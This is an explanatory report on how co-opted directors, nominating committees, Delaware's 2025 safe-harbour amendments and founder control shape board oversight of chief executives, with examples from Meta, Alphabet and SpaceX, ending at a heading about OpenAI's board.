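The signs are opposite in every row, which explains why the ordinary independence figure predicts so little. Suppose two ten-seat boards each have seven independent directors. On the first board, six of the seven joined before the chief executive, and on the second only one did. By these estimates, the second board would pay its chief executive about 10% more and react less to bad results. A researcher who compared the boards by independence alone would treat them as identical, because both score 0.7. Coles and colleagues think this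 is why decades of research on independent directors produced such mixed findings.

Directors who were on the board before the chief executive appear to monitor more than those who arrive later, even though they usually hired the chief executive and people tend to defend their own choices. If that tendency is at work here, something else outweighs it.

The two columns reflect much the same change, though, so they are not separate confirmations. Total independence changes slowly within a company, so when the co-opted group grows, the other group usually shrinks by about the same amount. The data also link a board's mix of directors to its outcomes without showing how any individual director behaved. The link could arise because co-opted directors defer, or because the directors who were there before the chief executive are now too few to win a vote. Coles and colleagues acknowledge that these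 earlier directors may have little influence when they are in the minority.

They also conclude that independent co-opted directors account for their main results more than the executives and business associates who join a board. The evidence is clearest for pay, which had no reliable link with the number of co-opted directors who were not independent. For dismissals and investment, both kinds of co-opted director were associated with weaker monitoring, so the safer reading there is that passing the formal test of independence did not make a co-opted director noticeably tougher.

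### How the mix changes as a chief executive stays

When Coles and colleagues grouped boards by how long the chief executive had been in office, about 69% of directors were independent in every group. But as tenure lengthened, independent directors who had joined before the chief executive were gradually replaced by co-opted ones, meaning those who joined afterward. This can happen without anyone planning it, because when directors retire, the board fills their seats with other independent people, all of whom count as co-opted.

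Spencer Stuart (2025), a firm that recruits executives and directors, reports that the average S&P 500 board has 10.7 members, of whom 9.2 are independent. These companies appointed 374 new independent directors in 2025, or about 0.8 per board. The table applies that rate to an average board to show how quickly newcomers would replace the independent directors who were there before the chief executive. This assumes that every newcomer replaces one of those directors and that no newcomer leaves.

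| Chief executive's years in office | Co-option | Non-co-opted independence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| 7.6 (the current average) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

At this rate, co-opted directors become a majority a little before the end of the seventh year. Real boards will vary a great deal. Half of them appointed no new independent director in 2025, and some newcomers leave early, which slows the change. The assumption about who leaves is reasonable for most boards, since departing directors had served 11.6 years on average, longer than the typical chief executive had been in the job. But it may become less accurate, because only 17% of the directors who left in 2026 had served for at least 15 years, down from 30% a year earlier, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026).

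An investor who reads that a board is 86% independent therefore learns very little about how many directors joined under the current chief executive. The investor can easily find this out by comparing the dates directors joined, which companies publish, with the date the chief executive took office.

### Other outcomes, good and bad

Dozens of later studies have applied the same measure to other corporate behavior. The researchers' data page at Temple University now offers co-option figures for 1996 to 2022. Most of the results reflect badly on co-opted boards. Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues, in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?* (2021), found more misconduct between 2001 and 2015 at American companies whose boards were more co-opted. In *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings* (2024), Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li report that such companies also keep more cash, and estimate that gaining one co-opted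 director has about the same effect as losing an independent one. Cash matters because managers can spend it without persuading a lender or new shareholders.

Co-opted boards may also shield a chief executive from people outside the company. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) links them to more takeover defences. A hostile buyer is one of the few outsiders who can remove a chief executive whom the board won't dismiss, so a board that adds these defences weakens a check on its own leniency. *Co-opted directors and corporate social responsibility* (2025) also found a contrast between the two groups of independent directors. Companies with more co-opted boards did worse on environmental and diversity measures, while independent directors appointed before the chief executive were associated with more social responsibility activity.

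A few findings are more favourable, notably that co-option is linked to more innovation, which job security may explain. *The bright side of co-opted boards* traces this link mainly to co-opted independent directors. Where there were more of them, however, the chief executive's pay and dismissal also depended less on performance, as in other studies. Coles and colleagues had found hints of a similar benefit in companies that relied heavily on specialised skills or research, where market value relative to assets rose with co-option. They called this result preliminary and did not publish the details.

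A board that responds weakly to poor returns can therefore protect either an incompetent chief executive or a patient one. Whether this benefits owners depends on how often early losses come from bad management rather than from investments that need time, so a steel distributor and a drug developer could reasonably want different boards. Higher pay without more risk, and worse reactions to acquisitions, are harder to defend this way, because neither obviously helps a company innovate.

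Having many studies can add less confidence than it seems to, because they use the same definition and many cover the same companies in overlapping years. A flaw in the definition would affect all of them. The most obvious danger is that successful chief executives may end up with both friendlier boards and less reason to be dismissed, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's model. Comparing a company with itself over time doesn't remove this problem, since the same company may have an excellent chief executive in one decade and a poor one in the next. Coles and colleagues tried to avoid it by using a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that forced some companies to add independent directors.

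## Is the appointment itself the cause?

An ideal experiment would assign board seats by lottery, so that the number of newcomers on a chief executive's board had nothing to do with the executive's talents. No company would agree to that, so researchers look for outside events that changed boards for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's performance. Coles and colleagues used one from 2002, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted rules requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors.

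### The 2002 rule change

Companies that already had an independent majority could keep their boards. The rest complied by adding independent directors. Suppose one of them had ten directors, four of them independent, and three of the ten had joined under the current chief executive. It adds three independent directors, so seven of thirteen are now independent. All three joined under the chief executive, so co-option rises from 0.30 to 0.46, even though he did nothing to earn a friendlier board.

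Simply comparing these companies before and after 2002 would not work, because much else changed at the same time. The new rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed that year, required audit and pay committees to be fully independent, boards to meet without management, and chief executives to certify the accounts. Any of these reforms could have affected pay or dismissals directly.

Coles and colleagues therefore measured how steeply pay rose with co-option in four groups of companies, and reasoned about which effects each slope must include. The slopes in this table are invented to show the method.

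| Companies and period | What the slope contains | Invented slope |
|---|---|---|
| Already compliant, 1996–2001 | true effect + distortion A | 0.6 |
| Already compliant, 2002–2010 | true effect + distortion A + other reforms | 0.5 |
| Not compliant, 1996–2001 | true effect + distortion B | 0.7 |
| Not compliant, 2002–2010 | true effect + other reforms | 0.3 |

A distortion is anything that makes co-option and pay increase together without one causing the other, such as a chief executive's success. The last row has no distortion, because the rule is assumed to have set the level of co-option there. The first two rows differ only by the other reforms, so those reforms must have changed the slope by −0.1. Removing that change from the last row leaves a true effect of 0.4.

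The next table gives the results. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 or more before they rule out chance.

| Outcome | Original estimate | Estimate from the rule change | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening of the link between returns and dismissal | 2.00 | 8.92 | 1.7 |
| Logarithm of pay | 0.23 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| Chief executive's gain from a 1% rise in the share price ($ thousand) | −285 | 836 | 1.2 |
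| Investment, as a share of assets | 0.006 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

Only the pay result is clearly distinguishable from zero. The dismissal result is in the same direction as before but meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, and the other two results are not reliably different from zero.

The new pay estimate is oddly large, though. It implies that one more co-opted director on a ten-seat board raises pay by about 9%, compared with about 2% in the original analysis. If successful chief executives earn more and also have more friendly directors, removing the influence of success should have shrunk the estimate, but it almost quadrupled. Either bias in the original analysis had hidden most of the effect, or pay rose at these companies for some other reason that the method did not account for.

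The dismissal estimate is too imprecise to show much about the size of the effect, since the data fit anything from slightly below zero to about 19. Its central value, 8.92, is also hard to believe. In the original analysis, the effect of returns on dismissal was −2.15 for a board with no co-opted directors. If that figure still held, 8.92 would mean that good returns made dismissal more likely once a quarter of the board was co-opted.

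### What the experiment has to assume

The method assumes that only the rule affected co-option at the companies it forced to change. This is plausible for the first two or three years. But the later period runs to 2010, and in that time directors retired, some chief executives left and successful ones stayed on, as at other companies. The distortion that the rule was supposed to remove could have returned over those years.

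The subtraction also works only if the other reforms changed the slope equally in both groups. That is doubtful, because companies without an independent majority probably had more to change. A board with four independent directors out of ten would have found it harder to fill several fully independent committees than a board with eight. If the reforms had a larger effect at companies without an independent majority, the subtraction removes the wrong amount.

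A more important problem for the question of who appoints overseers is that the rule set how many independent directors a company needed but let the company pick them. A dominant chief executive could fill three new seats with friends while a weaker one got three strangers, and co-option would rise equally at both companies. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding directors under the current chief executive, regardless of who chose them.

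### Who chose the newcomers?

Coles and colleagues also tried a more direct measure of the chief executive's influence, from earlier work by Shivdasani and Yermack. They counted a chief executive as involved in choosing directors if he sat on the nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. By this measure, chief executives were involved at about 54% of companies in 1998 and only 1.9% in 2010.

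If co-option reflected the chief executive's formal involvement in choosing directors, measures of the two should rise and fall together, but their correlation was only 0.11. When the researchers replaced co-option with formal involvement, the new measure predicted only higher investment. It had no link with the chief executive's pay or with how strongly dismissals and pay depended on performance.

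Serving under a chief executive may make directors lenient, almost regardless of who picked them. Or a seat on the committee may be a poor guide to a chief executive's influence, since chief executives can suggest names without sitting on it. The second explanation fits what committee members have told interviewers. It also explains why a measure that falls almost to zero by 2010 would predict so little.

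Classifying directors by whether they joined before or after the chief executive took office puts some of them in the wrong group. Graham and colleagues found that about a third of the board is replaced, on average, when a company appoints a new chief executive. Replacements who join just after he takes office count as co-opted, although the board that hired him may have recruited them. Conversely, a company president who expects to become chief executive may help recruit directors before his promotion, and these directors count as free of his influence.

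If such errors are random, they shrink the measured difference between the two groups, so directors whom the chief executive actually chose might be more lenient than the co-option studies suggest. But the errors may not be random, because powerful chief executives are probably better at getting their own candidates appointed. In that case, co-option partly measures the chief executive's power.

### Is a friendly board a reward for success?

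In the bargaining model, a chief executive who succeeds gets both a friendlier board and a safer job. Comparing how boards react to bad returns partly separates the effect of a friendly board from that of past success, but a good record can also justify a mild reaction to one bad year.

Suppose a perfectly strict board weighs every year of a chief executive's record equally. The latest results make up half of his record in his second year but only a tenth in his tenth, so the board should react much less to a bad tenth year than to a bad second year. By the tenth year, most of the directors will also have joined after him. The link between returns and dismissal would therefore weaken as co-option rose, even if no director felt any loyalty to him.

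One check by Coles and colleagues fits this explanation. When they left out co-option and used only the chief executive's tenure, longer tenure also went with a weaker link between returns and dismissal. But tenure had no effect on pay or investment, so a long record cannot easily explain the higher pay.

Graham and colleagues found that board independence fell only slightly over a chief executive's tenure, so any such reward would have to be small. The fall also came from the first seven decades of their data. In the last 15 years, companies with longer-serving chief executives still had less independent boards, but that link disappeared when the researchers followed each company over time, because some lasting difference between the companies explained it.

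Even the rise in board independence when a new chief executive takes over may have little to do with bargaining. Graham and colleagues suggest that succession planning plays a part. For example, a company may put several executives on the board as candidates for the top job, and the others may leave once it has chosen one.

Co-option can rise without a bargain. At recent rates of appointment, ordinary replacement of directors adds about 0.07 a year to it, roughly 50 times the yearly fall in independence that Graham and colleagues found. Success probably affects co-option mostly by keeping a chief executive in office long enough to outlast the directors who hired him. Tenure is therefore the main thing to control for. The dismissal result weakened when Coles and colleagues adjusted for tenure, so it is less secure than the pay result.

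### Departures that were not dismissals

Another weakness of the dismissal result is that it counts every departure before age 60 as forced. When market returns were average, one more co-opted director on a ten-seat board was associated with almost 50% higher odds of such a departure. That would be strange if all these departures were dismissals by loyal directors.

Part of the explanation is mechanical, because co-option tends to be highest in the year a chief executive leaves. Adjusting for tenure did not remove the pattern, but the adjustment assumes that co-option rises in a straight line with tenure. Co-option must level off, because it cannot exceed one.

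Early retirement could explain the rest and could also produce the main finding. Imagine two groups of equally strict boards, which dismiss 4% of chief executives after a bad year and 1% after a good one. The second group is heavily co-opted, and its chief executives are rich and secure enough that another 3% choose to retire before 60 each year, whatever the results. The age rule counts those retirements as dismissals, so it records 4% and 1% for the first group but 7% and 4% for the second. Dismissal then appears four times as likely after a bad year as after a good one in the first group, but less than twice as likely in the second. As in the real data, the more co-opted boards have more departures and a weaker link between departures and returns, even though they are no more lenient.

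The rule also makes the opposite mistake when it counts a chief executive whom the board forces out at 62 as retired. This error matters less. If the rule misses half of the dismissals after bad years and half after good years, the measured dismissal rates fall from 4% and 1% to 2% and 0.5%, but the ratio is still four to one.

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, avoid the problem by not sorting departures into forced and voluntary. They instead estimate how many departures are due to performance, and find that these are much more common than earlier studies concluded. Applying their approach to co-opted boards would be a better test than using the age rule. The pay result does not depend on the age rule.

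### Fraud, clawbacks and unreadable accounts

Research on fraud offers another way to separate the effect of appointments from that of success. In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015), Khanna, Kim and Lu studied 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006 and identified 309 frauds in which the chief executive was personally named. They measured what share of the directors, and what share of the four highest executives below him, had been appointed during his time in office.

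Researchers can only count the frauds that someone discovers, so a company whose loyal board helps to hide fraud will appear more honest than it is. Khanna and colleagues therefore estimated two equations together, one for the chance that a company commits fraud and one for the chance that it is detected. Companies whose chief executives had appointed more of the people around them were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. When a fraud was discovered, these chief executives were more likely to keep their jobs. All the estimates controlled for how long the chief executive had served.

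An earlier version of the study, *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014), describes the attempts to establish cause. One used the number of executives and directors who had died during the chief executive's tenure. A death creates an unplanned vacancy, so the chief executive gets to make an appointment he did not earn through success. This addresses the question more directly than the 2002 rule does, because it relies on differences in his opportunity to appoint people. However, losing an experienced finance chief could weaken a company's controls whoever replaces him. The researchers also used how remote the headquarters was, which is less convincing because remote companies may get less attention from reporters and regulators.

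Besides appointment, the fraud study looked at whether chief executives and their directors shared a former employer, university or club. In the 2015 version, these ties had no significant effect on fraud. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people feel more loyalty to someone who appointed them than to someone from the same university. Chief executives may still be appointing people who think as they do, but the result makes general friendliness a less likely explanation.

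Among the usual safeguards, only an independent audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors, weakened the link between appointments and fraud. So ordinary independence may still be useful when a committee has a narrow task and can question outside professionals.

Zaman and colleagues looked at misconduct more generally and found that it was 4.3% higher when co-option was one standard deviation higher, or about 104 cases where there would otherwise have been 100. The effect is small, but the study found signs of how it might arise. Co-opted directors proposed fewer items for the board's agenda and attended meetings less often.

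Boards can also protect a chief executive in advance. A clawback policy typically lets a company take back executives' pay if it has to correct its accounts. Huang, Lim and Ng (2019), in *Not clawing the hand that feeds you*, followed companies that adopted such policies between 2007 and 2013, when they were voluntary. A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option lowered the probability of having a clawback by about 12 percentage points. They compared each company with itself over time and controlled for the chief executive's tenure and for years when the chief executive was replaced. These controls matter because a new chief executive's contract is a natural occasion to add a clawback, and co-option is lowest then.

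The link was stronger when at least one co-opted director sat on the pay committee, and when the company had recently corrected its accounts, which made a clawback more likely to apply one day. Inattentive directors would have no reason to resist a clawback more when it was more likely to take money from the chief executive. However, companies rarely recover pay under these policies. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 242 companies that corrected their accounts after adopting a clawback, only three of which recovered any.

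Some later findings are statistically reliable but too small to matter much. Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Co-opted Boards and the Obfuscation of Financial Reports*, scored 9,620 annual reports on an index of how hard they are to read. A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option went with an increase of 0.18 points on an index that averages 83. The researchers describe this as 18 percentage points, but that figure is 0.18 multiplied by 100. They also compared companies within an industry instead of following each one over time, which leaves more room for other explanations. They estimated a larger increase, about 0.6 points, for a similar rise in ordinary board independence, yet few people would conclude that independent directors make reports harder to read.

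The readability effect was concentrated in companies with less able managers. Similarly, Miah and Hasan found that co-opted boards were less inclined to add takeover defences where more of the executives were women. If these differences are real, the harm from a co-opted board depends partly on who runs the company.

The favourable results need the same scrutiny. *Board co‐option and corporate environmental orientation* describes the research as mixed, with co-option linked to innovation but also to misconduct and a higher risk of default. Success may partly explain the link with innovation, since a chief executive whose inventions succeed keeps his job longer and so ends up with more co-opted directors. A company that dismisses the findings on pay as a by-product of success cannot consistently cite the findings on innovation as proof that its board works well.

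### When new directors make a board stricter

Research on board "refreshment" seems to contradict this. Al Dah, Dah and Frye (2023), in *Board Refreshment*, found that boards which had renewed their membership were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor performance, and tied the chief executive's pay more closely to results. Most new directors join under a sitting chief executive, so most of those who refresh a board are also co-opted.

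*The Governance Payoff of Board Refreshment*, the researchers' 2026 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an index covering seven characteristics of directors: gender, nationality, age, education, financial expertise, whether they are insiders, and whether they have interlocking board ties. An arrival or departure counts as refreshment only if it changes the board's makeup. Adding a financial expert counts if the board had none, but not if it already had four.

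In a follow-up, *Not All Rookie Directors Are the Same*, Al Dah, Dah and Stathopoulos (2026) studied S&P 1500 companies from 2007 to 2022 and looked separately at "rookies", directors with less than three years of board experience. A one-standard-deviation rise in refreshment by rookies strengthened the link between dismissals and accounting results by about 22.5%, and the link between dismissals and share returns by about 13.2%. The proportion of rookies on the board had no comparable effect.

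The two measures can therefore change independently, as these examples from a chief executive's sixth year show.

| What happens | Co-option | Refreshment |
|---|---|---|
| A director from before his time retires and someone similar replaces her | rises | none |
| A director from before his time retires and someone with a new background replaces her | rises | yes |
| A director who joined under him leaves and someone with a new background replaces her | unchanged | yes |

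In the first case the board loses someone who predates the chief executive and gains no new point of view. If most growth in co-option happens this way, co-opted boards could be more lenient on average while refreshed boards are stricter. Time may matter too, because refreshment measures what has changed since the previous year, while co-option accumulates over a chief executive's whole tenure. A new director might ask fewer awkward questions in her eighth year than in her first.

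Boards may also rarely combine many new directors with high co-option. According to the 2026 summary, boards bring in fewer new directors when the chief executive has served for a long time, which is when co-option tends to be highest. A board that has just changed its chief executive can have many new directors and very little co-option.

The refreshment studies also leave cause and effect unclear, because better-governed boards refresh more. Directors who were already willing to dismiss a failing chief executive may also be the ones who look for different kinds of colleagues. The index also doesn't record who proposed the new directors, so a board could count as refreshed even if the chief executive had filled it with loyal friends from different backgrounds.

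Li and Wahid (2018), in *Director tenure diversity and board monitoring effectiveness*, offer a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. In 13,903 yearly observations from 2000 to 2012, boards with a mix of long-serving and newer directors tied dismissals more closely to performance. Audit committees with such a mix had fewer corrections to the accounts, and pay committees with such a mix were less likely to overpay. The companies did not earn clearly better returns, and Li and Wahid leave readers to decide whether the mix was the cause.

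A ten-seat board would have such a mix if, for example, five members predate the chief executive and five have joined at intervals since. Its co-option would be only 0.5. If the chief executive replaced nearly everyone in his first three years, co-option would be close to one and the directors would all have served for about the same time. So new directors might strengthen a board while enough of the earlier ones remain, and weaken it once those have gone. The 2014 estimates could not have detected this turning point, because they rest on the assumption that each additional co-opted director has the same effect.

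## Does an independent nominating committee take the choice away from the chief executive?

The reforms of the early 2000s required boards to have independent majorities and put people who don't work for the chief executive in charge of finding new directors. If that worked, the directors who join during his tenure are no longer his choices, and a high level of co-option is less worrying than it looks.

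### What the exchanges require

The NYSE (2003) rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission approved that November, require a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. Most companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after January 15, 2004, or by October 31, 2004, if that came first. The committee must have a written charter and look for people who meet criteria the board has approved. It then either selects the candidates for the next annual meeting or recommends them to the board, which makes the selection. In the second case, a chief executive who sits on the board can vote on the recommendations.

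Nasdaq is more flexible and lets a listed company either set up a committee of independent directors or have its independent directors choose or recommend candidates in a vote that only they take part in.

Some provisions do limit the chief executive's influence. Under New York Stock Exchange guidance, the committee alone should hire, pay and dismiss any search firm, so the chief executive can't bring in a recruiter who works for him. Directors who are not managers must also meet regularly without management, which gives them a chance to discuss a candidate frankly.

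But under either exchange's rules the chief executive can still suggest names and comment on candidates, and an informal veto may give him more influence than a suggestion. Suppose a committee has ten good candidates and he has lunch with all of them. Three ask the hardest questions, and he tells the committee that those three would not fit in. The committee then chooses freely among the other seven. He has influenced the choice without proposing or voting on anyone, and the company can truthfully report that independent directors ran the whole process.

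The company also decides how directors join the committee and who can remove them. Current NYSE rules recommend only that the committee's charter cover these matters. A chief executive with influence over the full board may therefore have some say in who sits on the committee.

Some directors never go through the committee. If a contract entitles an outsider to name a director, the company can skip the process for that seat. A newly listed company needs only one independent committee member at first, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year, so the people who brought it to market may have filled most of the board seats by then. Companies in bankruptcy proceedings are exempt, although creditors have complained about how owners choose directors for failing companies. Foreign companies can follow their home country's practice, but FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE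 and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence* notes that they must disclose any significant differences.

### When chief executives sat on the committee

The best-known evidence for keeping chief executives off the nominating committee predates the reforms. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) found that when the chief executive sat on the committee, or no such committee existed, companies appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, outsiders with a conflict of interest.

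Requiring a majority of independent directors deals with part of that problem. They also found a problem that is harder to fix with a rule about independence. Even when a new director was independent, the company's share price responded significantly less well to the appointment if the chief executive had been involved in the selection. Investors seem to have valued independent directors less when the chief executive had helped choose them.

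In the 1998 version of the study, Shivdasani and Yermack report that independent directors appointed with the chief executive's involvement were more likely to sit on many other boards. A director who serves on six boards has less time for each, so she may be a weak monitor even if she feels no loyalty to the chief executive. Either way, he gets an overseer who passes the formal tests of independence and is unlikely to trouble him.

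The comparison does not show that the chief executive's involvement caused the difference. A board that lets him join the nominating committee is probably deferential in other ways too, and investors may expect little from any new director who joins the board. A committee without him might have chosen the same people.

Chief executives have since given up almost all of these formal roles. But in the disclosures that Ferri and colleagues collected from the 2010s, companies still named chief executives as the source of some new independent directors, so chief executives continued to take part in the search from outside the committee.

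### Influence without a vote

Researchers can look for informal influence after the reforms by studying audit committees, because the rules on their membership are especially strict. On the New York Stock Exchange, the committee must have at least three members, all independent, and at least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. The board decides who has that expertise, so a chief executive who wants little scrutiny can hope for a member who qualifies on paper but knows too little accounting to challenge him.

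Bedford (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, found that effective accounting experts were less likely to chair the audit committee where the chief executive was powerful. Where such experts were absent, powerful chief executives used the discretion that accounting rules allow to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. For example, a company about to miss a forecast by a cent a share might raise its reported profit by lowering its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay.

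Bedford found no evidence that good accountants avoid companies with domineering bosses, which makes it more likely that the companies were not choosing them. The study attributes the pattern to informal channels, including the chief executive's social ties with members of the nominating committee, and concludes that barring him from the nomination process may not be enough. The results are consistent with chief executives influencing the committee, but nobody observed them doing so. A committee might also avoid demanding accountants of its own accord because it admires a successful boss.

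Social ties of this kind are common. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) describes a study of about 2,000 American companies, published in *The Accounting Review*, in which almost 40% had audit committees with social ties to the chief executive. On those committees, an average of nearly half the members had such ties. Members with these ties could all still meet the standard of independence. Friendships from clubs, leisure groups and charity boards were associated with more manipulation of earnings, less audit effort and more concealment of financial distress.

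This seems at odds with the finding of Khanna and colleagues that shared employers, universities and clubs had no significant effect on fraud, but the two findings concern different outcomes. A friend on the audit committee might accept a flattering estimate or a smaller audit and still refuse to overlook a crime. Belonging to the same club may also be a better sign of friendship in one set of data than in the other. The fairly modest lesson for nominating committees is that a rule against employment and business ties still allows friends of the chief executive, and at least some of these friends seem to be less demanding overseers.

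Interviews, like those by Clune and colleagues, give a similar impression. Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues list significant involvement by the chief executive, fear of lawsuits and a lack of commitment to meaningful procedures among the obstacles that governance committees face. Directors, heads of internal audit and other specialists told them that these committees concentrate on legal compliance and on formal structures such as charters. A committee that works this way will reliably nominate people who pass the tests of independence, but it is less likely to ask why the chief executive strongly favoured one of them.

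An independent committee rules out the most obvious appointments and gives directors who want to resist the chief executive the authority to do so. How much they use that authority depends on the people on the committee, whom outsiders can't easily assess. Companies usually don't disclose who recommended a new director, and it would help if they did. But even complete disclosure would show only who suggested the successful candidate, and would leave out the people the chief executive talked the committee out of.

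### How Delaware treats a director's nominator

Courts have to decide how much a nomination matters when shareholders challenge a deal between the company and someone who helped choose its directors. Suppose a company buys a wind farm from its majority shareholder. A high price benefits that shareholder at the other investors' expense, so the company may ask a committee of directors to negotiate. If the majority shareholder put those directors on the board, a judge needs to know whether they bargained independently of the shareholder.

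The answer matters a great deal because it can affect which standard Delaware courts use to review such deals. Under the lenient "business judgment" standard, the court presumes that directors were faithful to their duties. Under "entire fairness", the defendants ordinarily have to prove that both the price and the process were fair. Cases under this stricter standard often survive an early motion to dismiss, which makes them expensive to defend. The 2024 *Match* decision applied it to deals in which a controlling shareholder gets a special benefit, unless an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved.

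In March 2025 Delaware's legislature replaced much of this with amendments to section 144 of its corporation law.

| | Under *Match* (2024) | Under the 2025 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Only a committee approves | The burden of proof can shift to the shareholder who sues, but the court still reviews fairness | The deal is protected if the committee meets the conditions |
| Only the other shareholders approve | The same | The deal is protected if the vote is informed and free of coercion |
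| The controlling shareholder takes the company private | Both approvals are needed for lenient review | Both approvals are needed for protection |
| Who must be disinterested on the committee | Every member | The board must find that every member is, but approval by a majority of those the court considers disinterested is enough |

A protected deal can't lead to damages, and a court can't block or undo it on the ground that directors or the controlling shareholder breached their duties. The committee must have the power to negotiate and reject the deal, and must act in good faith and without gross negligence. But for most deals, the committee's approval no longer needs to be backed by a vote of the other shareholders, so more now depends on whether its members are really disinterested.

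The amendments also make that harder to dispute. They introduced the strong presumption in favour of directors who meet the exchange's criteria for independence, and the rule that nomination by an interested person is not by itself evidence against a director. For a deal with a controlling shareholder, the board also applies those criteria to a director's ties with that shareholder. To overcome the presumption, the Delaware Code requires the person suing to have "substantial and particularized facts" about the director's interest in the deal or relationship with someone who has one.

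The rule on nominations goes slightly further than *Aronson*, where selection by the person in control was not enough to show that a director was beholden to him. Under the amended law, selection alone is not even evidence of that. It may still matter in combination with other facts, such as a long friendship or a series of earlier appointments by the same person.

A shareholder of the energy company Clearway soon challenged the amendments. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) recorded that Clearway had bought an asset related to a wind project in Idaho from its majority shareholder in April 2024. The price was $107 million at first and $117 million when the deal closed. A committee approved the deal, and shareholders did not vote on it. Clearway's board had found the committee's members independent under the New York exchange's standards. According to the complaint, most of that board had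 conflicts of interest itself, and Clearway overpaid for the asset.

In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (February 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments, including their application to deals made before they became law. The shareholder had argued that the amendments stripped the Court of Chancery of powers that the state constitution guarantees. The justices disagreed because that court still hears these claims, though under rules less favourable to the people who bring them. They considered only what the legislature is allowed to do, so the ruling does not establish whether directors are impartial towards those who nominate them.

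There are good reasons not to presume that directors are biased because of who nominated them. If a majority shareholder's support disqualified a director, hardly any director would qualify. The majority shareholder would then have little reason to set up a committee with real power to refuse him, because it would give him no legal protection. Without that committee, the other shareholders would lose a negotiator who might have won them a better price.

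A presumption of bias would also be unfair to many individual directors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of a controlling shareholder's nominees would go easy on him, compared with 15% of other directors. Even with a gap that large, a judge who presumed bias would be wrong about seven nominees in ten. The research on co-option likewise shows average differences between boards, while a court has to judge particular people.

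The objection is that the protections all depend on one another. A controlling shareholder elects the board. The board then decides that his nominees are independent, using criteria that don't include who nominated them, and the court presumes that the board was right. A shareholder who sues must rebut that presumption with detailed facts about private relationships, which outsiders find hard to get. No one has to examine why the controlling shareholder wanted these particular people. In the invented example, his nominees are twice as likely as other directors to go easy on him, and a careful investor would want to know that even though it proves nothing about any one of them.

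According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many people saw the amendments as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of leaving the state because of recent court decisions. That possible motive is a reason not to read the rule on nominations as a finding about how directors behave, though it doesn't make the rule wrong. The rule also applies only to deals in which someone has a conflict of interest. It can protect a board's approval of a chief executive's pay, but it has no bearing on whether the same directors would dismiss him after three bad years.

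### Where the founder holds the votes

An independent nominating committee matters least at a company whose founder has most of the votes. Both exchanges exempt such controlled companies from having one. Even if the company sets one up voluntarily, the committee can only propose people the founder is willing to elect.

The stock exchanges' exemption for controlled companies makes sense when the controlling owner and the chief executive are different people. An owner with a fortune at stake has a strong reason to watch the chief executive closely, and does not need a committee to find directors who will. This reasoning fails when the owner is also the chief executive, but the exemption still applies.

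They do leave the audit committee in place, the one ordinary safeguard that weakened the link between appointments and fraud in research by Khanna and colleagues. But at a controlled company the founder can vote the members of that committee off the board too.

Delaware law defines control more broadly than the stock exchanges do. A founder who runs the company and holds 40% of the votes is below the exchange's threshold of one half, so the company still needs an independent nominating committee. Delaware law can still treat him as a controlling shareholder, because a third of the votes is enough if he also has managerial authority and power equivalent to a majority owner's. The exchange therefore expects the committee to choose directors independently of a founder whom a court may regard as able to decide the election.

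Three of the largest AI developers belong to companies with dominant founders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair and has about 60% of the shareholder votes. A board committee handles nominations and pay. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced three new directors: Dana White, head of the fighting league UFC; John Elkann, head of the investment company Exor; and the technology investor Charlie Songhurst. Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the banker Dina Powell McCormick followed in April. The committee may have examined all five carefully, but none could have kept a seat for long against Zuckerberg's wishes.

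When a founder controls most of the votes, election results can make a director look more popular with other shareholders than they are. Suppose the founder casts 60% of the votes for a director and every other shareholder votes. A director who wins 80% of the total has the support of only half of the remaining votes, and one who wins 70% has only a quarter.

At Alphabet, which owns Google, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes, and both sit on the board. The exchange's exemption covers companies controlled by an individual, a group or another company. Neither founder has a majority alone, so Alphabet qualifies only if the two count as a group. It has a nominating committee anyway. The more important difference from Meta is that neither founder is chief executive. Sundar Pichai has held that job since 2019 and has few votes of his own. Most of the outside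 directors on the 2025 board joined before he took over, and the newest, R. Martin Chávez, joined in 2022. Other people therefore largely chose the board that oversees Pichai, and Page and Brin can together replace him.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is more like Meta. Elon Musk founded the company, runs it and controls most of the votes. He had an interest on both sides when SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Delaware law offers protection for this kind of deal if a disinterested committee approves it, but that law did not apply because SpaceX had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

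Co-option doesn't help in judging the boards of Meta and SpaceX. Zuckerberg and Musk have been in charge since the beginning, so every outside director joined under them, and there is no earlier group to compare them with. A better test is whether a director could keep her seat after opposing the founder. The founder's voting power makes that unlikely unless the company's rules reserve some seats for the other shareholders to fill.

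## Who chose OpenAI's directors after November 2023?

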